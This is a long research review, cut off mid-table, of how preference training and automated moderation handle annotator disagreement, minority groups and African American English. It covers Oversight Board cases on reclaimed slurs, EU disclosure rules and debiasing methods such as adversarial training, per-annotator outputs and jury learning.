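Language models used for moderation have usually learned from people's choices between answers as well as from labels. After pretraining, developers typically fine-tune a model on example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that get high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the choices without a separate reward model.

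A standard reward model gives each answer one score and has no information about who rated it. If raters disagree, the score has to combine their judgements.

### From 60% to 98%

Suppose that raters compare two answers to the question of whether a remark is offensive. 60% prefer answer A, that the remark is harmless, and 40% prefer answer B, that it is offensive. Most reward models assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater chooses A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

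P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

For this to equal 60%, the gap must be ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The chat model then learns to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The penalty is a weight λ multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of the answers are from the old ones. The best solution multiplies the original odds of A against B by

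exp([*r*(A) − *r*(B)] / λ)

If the model started out giving each answer half the time, a weight of 1 makes the odds of answer A 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time. That reproduces the raters' split, as a soft label would. A weight of 0.1 makes the odds 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time, which is nearly the same as a majority vote.

The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, and that training finds the best solution. The result also depends on how often the model originally gave each answer. If it had given answer B 90% of the time, it would give answer A 86% of the time after training with a weight of 0.1, and 14% with a weight of 1. Whether a weight of 0.1 is small depends on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight.

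### What a single score leaves out

The 60–40 split does not show how much each side cares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

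Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of raters choose the answer without it. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with a weight of 0.1 would leave it mentioning the grant about once in a million answers. Training could likewise favour a slur that mildly amuses most raters and badly hurts a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

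With three or more answers, the majority's favourite does not always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters see every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. Suppose 60% of raters rank "harmless" first, "it depends who is speaking" second and "offensive" last, while the other 40% rank "it depends" first, "offensive" second and "harmless" last.

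| Answer | Wins against "harmless" | Wins against "it depends" | Wins against "offensive" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "It depends" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Offensive" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"It depends" gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer "harmless" to both "it depends" and "offensive". If the developers had left out "offensive", which is nobody's first choice, "harmless" would have received the highest reward. Preference training can therefore favour a compromise over the majority view, depending on which answers the developers include.

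Collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem of intensity. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons have hidden context, no method can always use them to recover the ranking of answers by average benefit. Ordinary preference learning does recover this ranking if the raters' differences act like random noise that affects every answer equally, but differences over a slur that hurts one group more than others do not act this way.

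They propose that reward models estimate a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates possible disagreement. They tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred that answer 25.1% of the time. A version that judged answers by the low end of their range did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. But these raters had been given different instructions, so the test does not show whether the method would detect disagreement when a few raters belong to a minority group.

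### How much satisfaction is lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe RLHF as serving a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They measure the loss to real users as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average satisfaction they could have had.

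Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. No method can guarantee less than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time, and the minimum distortion is 2.5. RLHF does worse. With a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and under some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit.

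An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the three-answer example, it would always choose "harmless", which beats each of the others 60–40. The method with the better guarantee for average satisfaction can therefore favour the majority more than RLHF does.

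A method can also do well on average but serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap, by letting the model answer members of different groups differently. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst cases in the theory, though people may disagree less about coffee than about slurs. The method also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and it suits chatbots better than moderation, because a site that deletes a comment usually deletes it for everyone.

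### Does training amplify the larger side?

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested amplification directly. They took survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, then used them to train three base models, which had only been pretrained.

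On questions that the training data covered, every model expressed the more common group's view more often than that view appeared in the data. The effect was strong after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, and when training ended with DPO. It was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore amplify the majority view without preference training, and some kinds of preference training reduce the amplification.

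When the models reasoned before answering, as many current models do by default, their answers roughly matched the mix in the data. On questions the training data did not cover, the models also moved towards the more common group, but less strongly.

One-sided models were harder to correct with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of data made a model treat the two groups equally, whatever its starting point. DPO-trained models changed little when given a balanced mix, and the most one-sided ones needed data in which the opposing group was a clear majority.

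The study shows how a known imbalance affects answers to survey questions, but not how unbalanced companies' own preference data is. It also represented each group by its most common answer, so it could not measure what happened to minority views within groups.

### Whose opinions do tuned models give?

The best-known evidence about commercial models comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who had chosen it. They scored how closely the two matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

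| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model best matched moderates and poorer people, while the tuned model best matched liberals and richer people. But the tuned model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, even liberals. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on one answer, and no group agrees that much. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answers, it resembled liberals and moderates. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%.

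This looks like the jump from 60% to 98%, but the model exaggerated the majority view among self-described liberals, who are a minority of Americans, rather than the majority view of the American public. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the raters described in an OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They could not confirm the connection because OpenAI had not said who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model behaved much like its base models, so human feedback does not always have this effect.

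These models are long out of date, but later work has found similar patterns. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (January 2026) cites several studies in which models gave left-leaning opinions, and says that models' answers vary less than people's, especially after instruction tuning. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), models matched opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar and Egypt. All such results need some caution, since research cited in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that models' survey answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

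### Whose judgements of offensive text?

A model that gives liberal answers to poll questions may not judge slurs as liberals do, so moderation has to be studied separately. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected judgements from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. Some judged whether 300 actions were socially acceptable, and others judged whether 300 texts were hate speech. The researchers averaged each demographic group's ratings of each item and correlated the averages with the output of several systems, including GPT-4 and the moderation services Perspective and Rewire.

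| Annotators | GPT-4, social acceptability | GPT-4, hate speech | Perspective, hate speech | Rewire, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Asian | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Black | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Latino | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mainly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. Their figures on race support this more strongly for social acceptability than for hate speech. GPT-4 matched White and Black annotators' hate-speech ratings about equally well, and Perspective matched White annotators' ratings less well than those of the other three groups.

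Group size also affects these correlations. White annotators supplied about six hate-speech ratings per text and Black annotators about one. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so a system that treated both groups alike would still tend to correlate better with the White average. That could explain some of Rewire's gap. The study did not compare GPT-4 with its base model, so it cannot show what preference training changed.

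Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, made that comparison with 23 open-weight models, including 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions. The models rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, tweets for intimacy and emails for politeness. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with the ratings given by different groups, and checked that unequal numbers of annotators did not explain the differences.

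Both kinds of model matched White annotators better than Black ones on average, but tuning narrowed the gap from 0.089 to 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence that tuning does not always move models further towards the majority group. However, these averages combine all three tasks, and instruction tuning can include both supervised and preference training, so the study does not isolate the effect of preference training on offensiveness ratings.

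When the researchers told a model whose perspective to take, tuning moved it closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The effect was strongest on offensiveness. In one example, four women rated a profane comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%.

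### Do reward models mark down African American English?

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on dialect at this stage of training. In *Rejected Dialects*, they tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to convert the text into AAE, which they call African American Language. All 17 models picked the better answer less often when the text was in AAE, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

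Some of the errors concerned safety. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but scored an answer that supplied a number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave the standard English answers higher scores than the AAE versions, even when the prompt was in AAE. A chat model trained with these rewards would learn to avoid AAE. But AAE speakers rated the software's respelled sentences as only moderately natural, about 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have penalised awkward writing.

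Results for human-written AAE support that explanation. On 2,365 pairs of these texts and their standard English versions, six models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. This test is also limited, because the texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. The evidence suggests that reward models judge software-generated AAE less accurately, but a general bias against human-written AAE remains unproven.

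Tuned models do not always choose standard English either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a multiple-choice test in which Microsoft's tuned Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation of an AAE tweet 40.1% of the time, while Google's Gemma 3, also tuned, chose it 63.4% of the time.

Some AAE speakers may also prefer a chatbot that answers in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than a standard English one. A low reward for an answer in AAE is not a judgement that AAE is offensive, and none of these tests measured how often a model would remove a harmless AAE post.

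### Developers' rules and uneven strictness

Developers also decide what their models should refuse, whatever most raters or most of the public think. In the Wikipedia tests by Dai and colleagues, which covered 421 social and political topics, the systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. DeepSeek's model, unlike OpenAI's, often refused topics that are politically sensitive in China, where the law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". These differences are more likely to come from company policy and law than from the views of most raters.

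Policy could also make a model stricter about remarks on some groups than about equivalent remarks on others. Results from two studies suggest that strictness is uneven. In the tests by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly flagged counterspeech defending Jewish people far more often than counterspeech defending women, though the replies were worded differently and some may have been harder to interpret. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged nearly every ToxiGen text about Jewish people.

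Neither result shows that preference training was responsible. Jigsaw's early classifier was too strict about the word "gay" without any preference training.

A better test would compare how the base and tuned versions of the same model treat remarks that differ only in the group they name, such as "Women are bad drivers" and "Men are bad drivers". If only the tuned version treated the two remarks differently, the tuning would be the cause. Researchers would still need to compare versions trained with and without human preferences to separate the raters' influence from that of the developers' rules and example answers.

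## What has happened to minority users on real platforms?

Test sets measure a classifier alone, but a real platform can make a mistake at several points. Software or users flag a post, and then a program or a person applies a written rule to it. Platforms rarely publish which step caused a particular error.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, classifiers at Sony PlayStation scored positive remarks about protected groups as probably discriminatory because they had learned from content that had already been moderated. Jigsaw's early classifier had a similar problem with the word "gay".

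### Who loses posts and accounts?

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". They deliberately recruited many transgender people, members of racial minorities and conservatives.

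Transgender participants were more likely than cisgender participants to have lost content (46% compared with 26%) or an account (19% compared with 10%). Conservatives also lost content and accounts more often than moderates. Black participants were not significantly more likely than white participants to lose content, but 16% of them had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

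In a second survey, 207 people from these three groups described what they had lost. The table shows the share of each group that mentioned certain kinds of content. Some people belonged to more than one group.

| Removed content | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 18.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
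| "Adult" content that seemed to follow the rules | 2.9% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| Criticism of a dominant group | 1.4% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservative participants mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black participants more often lost posts about their identities that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. One transgender participant lost a post that said "Men are trash" in reference to their own sexual assault. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for transgender participants than for Black participants, only 11 of whom described losing a post about racism or racial justice.

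The researchers, who acknowledge that they are all politically liberal, could not see the posts and judged from the participants' own descriptions whether each one had broken the rules. The survey also left out removals that people accepted as fair, and people who post a lot have more posts that could be removed. Participants thought that the platform itself had removed the content in 68% of cases and a volunteer moderator or administrator in 23%, but users usually can't tell whether a classifier or an employee made the platform's decision.

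Unequal removal rates do not prove unequal treatment. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* describes a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users in which conservatives were more likely to be suspended but also shared far more low-quality information.

A company's own records don't depend on users' memories. Haimson and colleagues cite press reports that Facebook researchers in 2019 tested a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that it would disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. Managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. Software caused this disparity, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the accounts had broken the rules.

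### When the rule is the problem

Facebook's written rules on hate speech did not account for differences in power between groups. ProPublica reported in 2017 that the company trained moderators to protect white men but not Black children, because the rules covered race and sex but not age. Facebook's algorithms also treated disparaging remarks about white and Black people alike.

In 2020 Facebook changed its automated detection to give lower priority to insults against white people and men, according to internal documents obtained by the Washington Post. The written policy still prohibited these insults, so moderators could remove them when users reported them. A rule that treats all races alike is easier to apply and defend than one that requires a company to decide which groups are dominant in each country. But it can lead the company to remove an angry remark by someone describing abuse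 they suffered.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a similar problem with its blanket ban on the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr". Reuters' *Meta's oversight board urges company to end ban on Arabic word "shaheed"* (2024) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, found the ban "overbroad" after a year-long review. The Board was especially worried that journalists would avoid reporting on people and groups that Meta had designated as dangerous. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because it would have enforced the same rule more thoroughly.

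### Arabic and Hebrew

Software and human reviewers have also made mistakes with Arabic posts. Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to review how it moderated content during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. BSR's 2022 report found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta's moderators were less accurate with Palestinian Arabic, which led to "false strikes" on users' accounts, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta's most-moderated word*.

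BSR also found that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Even if the Arabic classifier had made no mistakes, Meta would probably have caught a larger share of hostile posts in Arabic than in Hebrew, because more of the Hebrew posts would have gone unnoticed until a user reported them.

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), reports that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". The figure comes from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. It probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since Meta can hardly have deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. Precision would then be very low, but the false positive rate would still be unknown.

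### Reclaimed words before the Oversight Board

Some Oversight Board decisions describe how an error happened. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. The Board ruled in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) that Meta's policy allowed the post.

Before that, five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, had reviewed the post. According to the case summary on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the first left it up after a user reported it, and the second removed it after another report. The third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it after a further report, and the fifth rejected the poster's second appeal. Three of the five chose removal, so a majority vote would also have reached the wrong answer.

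The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a 2025 case in which a user posted a political poem spread over several images. Nobody reported the post, but software correctly flagged two slurs in one image and sent it to a moderator. The review system showed the moderator only that image, without the context needed to understand the slurs, and the moderator removed it. A second moderator rejected the user's appeal. The Board criticises the way Meta reviews such sets of images.

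Meta made the opposite mistake with a Brazilian post from September 2025 about older lesbian couples. It removed an image that contained no slur, apparently because two other images in the set used a reclaimed slur. According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, Meta later acknowledged that the images together presented the word positively.

Such errors can cost people money. In *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, which the Oversight Board decided in April 2025, a performer had used a reclaimed form of the f-slur in a post calling themselves a "martyr". The performer told the Board that the post helped them get bookings.

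The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts, which Meta removed after their authors published them between April and November 2025:

- A drag queen used a Greek slur for gay men to describe themselves in a podcast clip.
- A Turkish speaker in Berlin did the same with a Turkish slur.
- A Facebook user in Ecuador affectionately called a friend "cholo", a word that others have used to insult Indigenous and mixed-race people.
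- A white American rapper answered a Black rapper's use of the n-word by repeating the lines with "cracker" in its place.
- An Indian user told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose surname is also used as a caste slur.

In *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta admits that all five removals were errors. Neither Meta nor the Board says whether software or a moderator made them. The cases also do not show how common such errors are, because the Board issues this type of decision only after Meta has reversed itself.

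Meta may have better figures. In September 2024 the Board asked the company to publish its internal accuracy audits in a form that allows comparison across languages or regions. Meta had not shared the data by June 2026, although it had launched a first version of a new system for measuring accuracy.

### The case for automation

Platforms have good reasons to moderate with software. It can check far more posts than people can, act before anyone has seen a post, and spare moderators some of the worst material. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, and had done so before any human saw it (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). That figure doesn't measure how much harmless content the software flagged or how much terrorist content it missed.

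Minorities also suffer when platforms leave abuse up. A Polish far-right coalition used a racially offensive term in a Facebook post that received more than 150,000 views. Users reported it for hate speech 15 times, but Meta kept it up after a human review, according to Digital Watch's *Meta's oversight board seeks public input on immigration posts*. The Oversight Board later ruled that Meta should remove it. Meta also left up a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*.

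In 2025 Meta began relying more on user reports and less on automatic detection for hateful conduct, to reduce mistaken removals. That should protect some harmless posts that a classifier would flag. But someone, often the person targeted, has to see the abuse before reporting it. Reports can also reflect majority tastes, since people who dislike seeing gay couples or hearing about racism can report posts that break no rule. In the Arabic case, moderators twice removed a legitimate post after such reports.

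### From classifiers to models that read the rules

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation, in 98% of the languages spoken by people online. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

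The written policy given to a language model can include exceptions. Meta's policy, for example, allows slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way" when the speaker's intention is clear. A model shown the whole Argentine poem would have had more context than the moderator who saw one image. But a model may still apply an exception badly. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, it also became more lenient towards derogatory uses.

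Coverage of 98% of languages also doesn't guarantee accuracy in all of them. A 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report, cited by York and McSherry, found errors and inconsistencies in labelled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because developers had hired few annotators who spoke them. A model given the policy may need fewer such labels, but it still has to interpret the language correctly, and developers need reliable labels to test whether it does.

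York and McSherry consider automated moderation permanent, so they ask under what conditions companies should use it. They acknowledge that AI could become more precise but argue that safeguards have not kept up with its use.

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on the use of language models in content moderation, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how to test for bias. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, responded with examples of coded hate, including a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

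The Board has early access to Meta's new system and will use what it learns to guide the whole industry. That access is confidential, and there appear to be no public figures on how often the system wrongly removes minority users' posts.

### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish reports on their moderation. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. When platforms remove a post, they must also tell the user why and whether they used automated means.

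These figures can reveal a gap between languages, such as Greek and German, but not between groups who speak the same language. Suppose that when software removes English posts, 30% of the removals are wrong for AAE speakers and 5% are wrong for everyone else. If AAE speakers wrote 1% of the removed posts, the overall error rate would be 5.25%. Nobody reading the report could tell from that figure that AAE speakers faced six times the usual rate.

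The law also doesn't prescribe one way to decide what counts as an error. If a platform counts only the removals that its own moderators reverse, it will miss cases like the Argentine poem, where the moderators repeated the mistake. Differences in error rates between languages can also mislead. If the published rate is the share of removals that were wrong, it tends to be higher in languages with less abuse, even when the software treats harmless posts the same way in every language.

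Very large platforms must also assess whether their moderation endangers fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and take measures to reduce the risks. The Oversight Board (2025) recommends judging those measures by the human-rights tests it uses in its own cases, including whether a restriction on speech is necessary and proportionate. A risk assessment could include error rates for different groups, but the law does not specifically require them. The Turkish speaker's video from Berlin would probably not even appear in the figures broken down by language, because Turkish is not an official EU language.

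## Which remedies work, and at what cost?

Publishing error rates can expose a disparity but does not remove it. Researchers have tried to remove it at every stage, from choosing annotators to training the classifier. The remedies that take the least effort keep the annotators' labels and change only how the classifier learns from them.

### Hiding dialect from the classifier

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which sets two parts of a model against each other. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a classifier predicts whether the tweet is abusive and an adversary guesses whether it is in AAE. Training adjusts the encoder to lower

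α *L*(classifier's prediction, annotators' label) + (1 − α) *L*(adversary's guess, 0.5)

where *L* measures error. The second part is lowest when the adversary's guess is 0.5, meaning that it can't tell the dialect. The researchers set α to 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

With the Founta dataset, this lowered the share of harmless AAE tweets that the model labeled abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With the Davidson dataset, the share of harmless AAE tweets labeled offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%.

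Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as toxic, and Xia and colleagues suggest that the remaining 49 were too few for a fair test. But the share flagged as toxic also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on 20,000 other AAE tweets that the researchers assumed were harmless. A more likely explanation is that the training data was just as lopsided, so the model saw hardly any harmless AAE tweets.

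The method also removed only some of the information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about ten points, and further training ruined the detection of hate speech. Hiding the dialect may not be the right aim, either. A reader has to recognise AAE to know that "his ass" can mean "him", and annotators became more lenient when told a tweet's likely dialect.

### Correcting the labels

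*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared three other approaches on the Founta dataset. Debiased training trained the main model alongside a deliberately biased one, which was given only each tweet's likely dialect, to discourage the main model from using dialect as a shortcut. Data filtering kept only the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify, because easy examples may teach shortcuts.

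The last approach changed the labels. The researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

The table shows how often the resulting classifiers flagged harmless AAE tweets and how often they flagged tweets by people who reported their race in the survey that Sap and colleagues used.

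| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets | African American users | White users | Ratio between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Correcting the labels worked best, but the classifier still flagged African American users' tweets about one and a half times as often as the comparison group's. Filtering reduced false positives on tweets in African American English but worsened the ratio between the two groups' flagging rates.

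GPT-3's rewriting changed more than the dialect. It turned "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you" and replaced the n-word with "guy", so the classifier judged each tweet without the word that had probably triggered it. The new labels for these two tweets seem right, but the same procedure could soften a real insult and so lead the classifier to label the tweet harmless. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84%. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE. They recommend that people write the translations and that AAE speakers help with the labelling.

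Debiased training can further reduce the wrongful flagging of tweets with swear words, but it also lowers accuracy more. With a version aimed at swear words, the classifier flagged 43.7% of the harmless tweets containing them, down from 64.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, although part of that drop may have come from the classifier no longer matching incorrect labels. No version did well on slurs. The published rates imply that the test set had only 14 harmless tweets containing slurs or similar terms for minorities, and most versions flagged 12 of them.

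### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* describes a way to keep annotators' judgements separate until the final decision. A single BERT model has shared layers that learn from every post, and a separate final layer for each annotator that learns only from that person's labels. The researchers tested it on 27,665 posts from Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. The model's decision on each post was the majority vote of its 18 predictions.

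| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model gained two points of F1 with less than two extra minutes of training, but it did so by flagging fewer posts. Of every 100 posts that the majority considered hateful, it missed about nine more than the model trained on majority labels. That may suit people whose harmless posts are often removed, but not the people whom hateful posts target.

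The variance of the model's outputs, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.049 when its verdict was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A site could therefore send posts to a moderator when the variance is high.

The method needs many labels from each person. In a dataset on emotions with 82 annotators, it beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. When the researchers removed the 29 people with the fewest labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Removing people who labelled little is risky if they include the few annotators from a minority group.

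*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one output for each cluster. It reports better results than using majority labels or modelling each annotator individually, and less computation than individual modelling. Clustering doesn't require annotators to state their race or gender, but it could still hide the judgement of someone who agrees with nobody else. As in the HateXplain experiment, a final vote can also override minority judgements that the model has learned to predict.

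### Choosing a jury

A developer can choose whose predicted ratings count instead of counting every annotator equally. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer fill 12 jury seats by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. For each new comment, the model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate it from 0 to 4. It then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages so that one unusual jury can't decide the outcome. A comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic".

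The model works like a film recommender, predicting each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's groups and that person's earlier ratings. On Kumar and colleagues' dataset, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version that used people's groups but not their individual ratings was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using the individual ratings. Among the racial groups the researchers reported, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

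Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform. In the 16 responses they could analyse, non-White jurors held about three quarters of the seats, compared with about a quarter of the votes in the original dataset. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. *The Consensus Trap* cites this figure as 14%.

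The result probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. The two models differed even when they were predicting the same people's ratings. For comments with ten annotators, the jury model's prediction of their average rating was off by 0.27 and the standard classifier's by 0.41. Comparing the moderators' juries with ordinary ones using the same model would have isolated the effect of the jurors. The researchers also do not report how many verdicts changed to "toxic" and how many to "not toxic", so it is unclear which of the two harms the juries reduced.

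The makeup of a jury can also depend on the comment. In one example, women get half the seats if a tweet contains "#metoo", and Black jurors get half if it contains "#blm". Most abuse has no such hashtag, so a practical system needs another way to tell whom a comment is about.

### Predicting what the target group would say

Fleisig and colleagues built a system that estimates how members of the group a comment might harm would rate that comment. One language model identifies the group. Another predicts how an annotator would rate the comment from 0 to 4, given a description of the annotator and their answers to a short survey about life online.

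| Prediction | Error from the text alone | Error with annotator information | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
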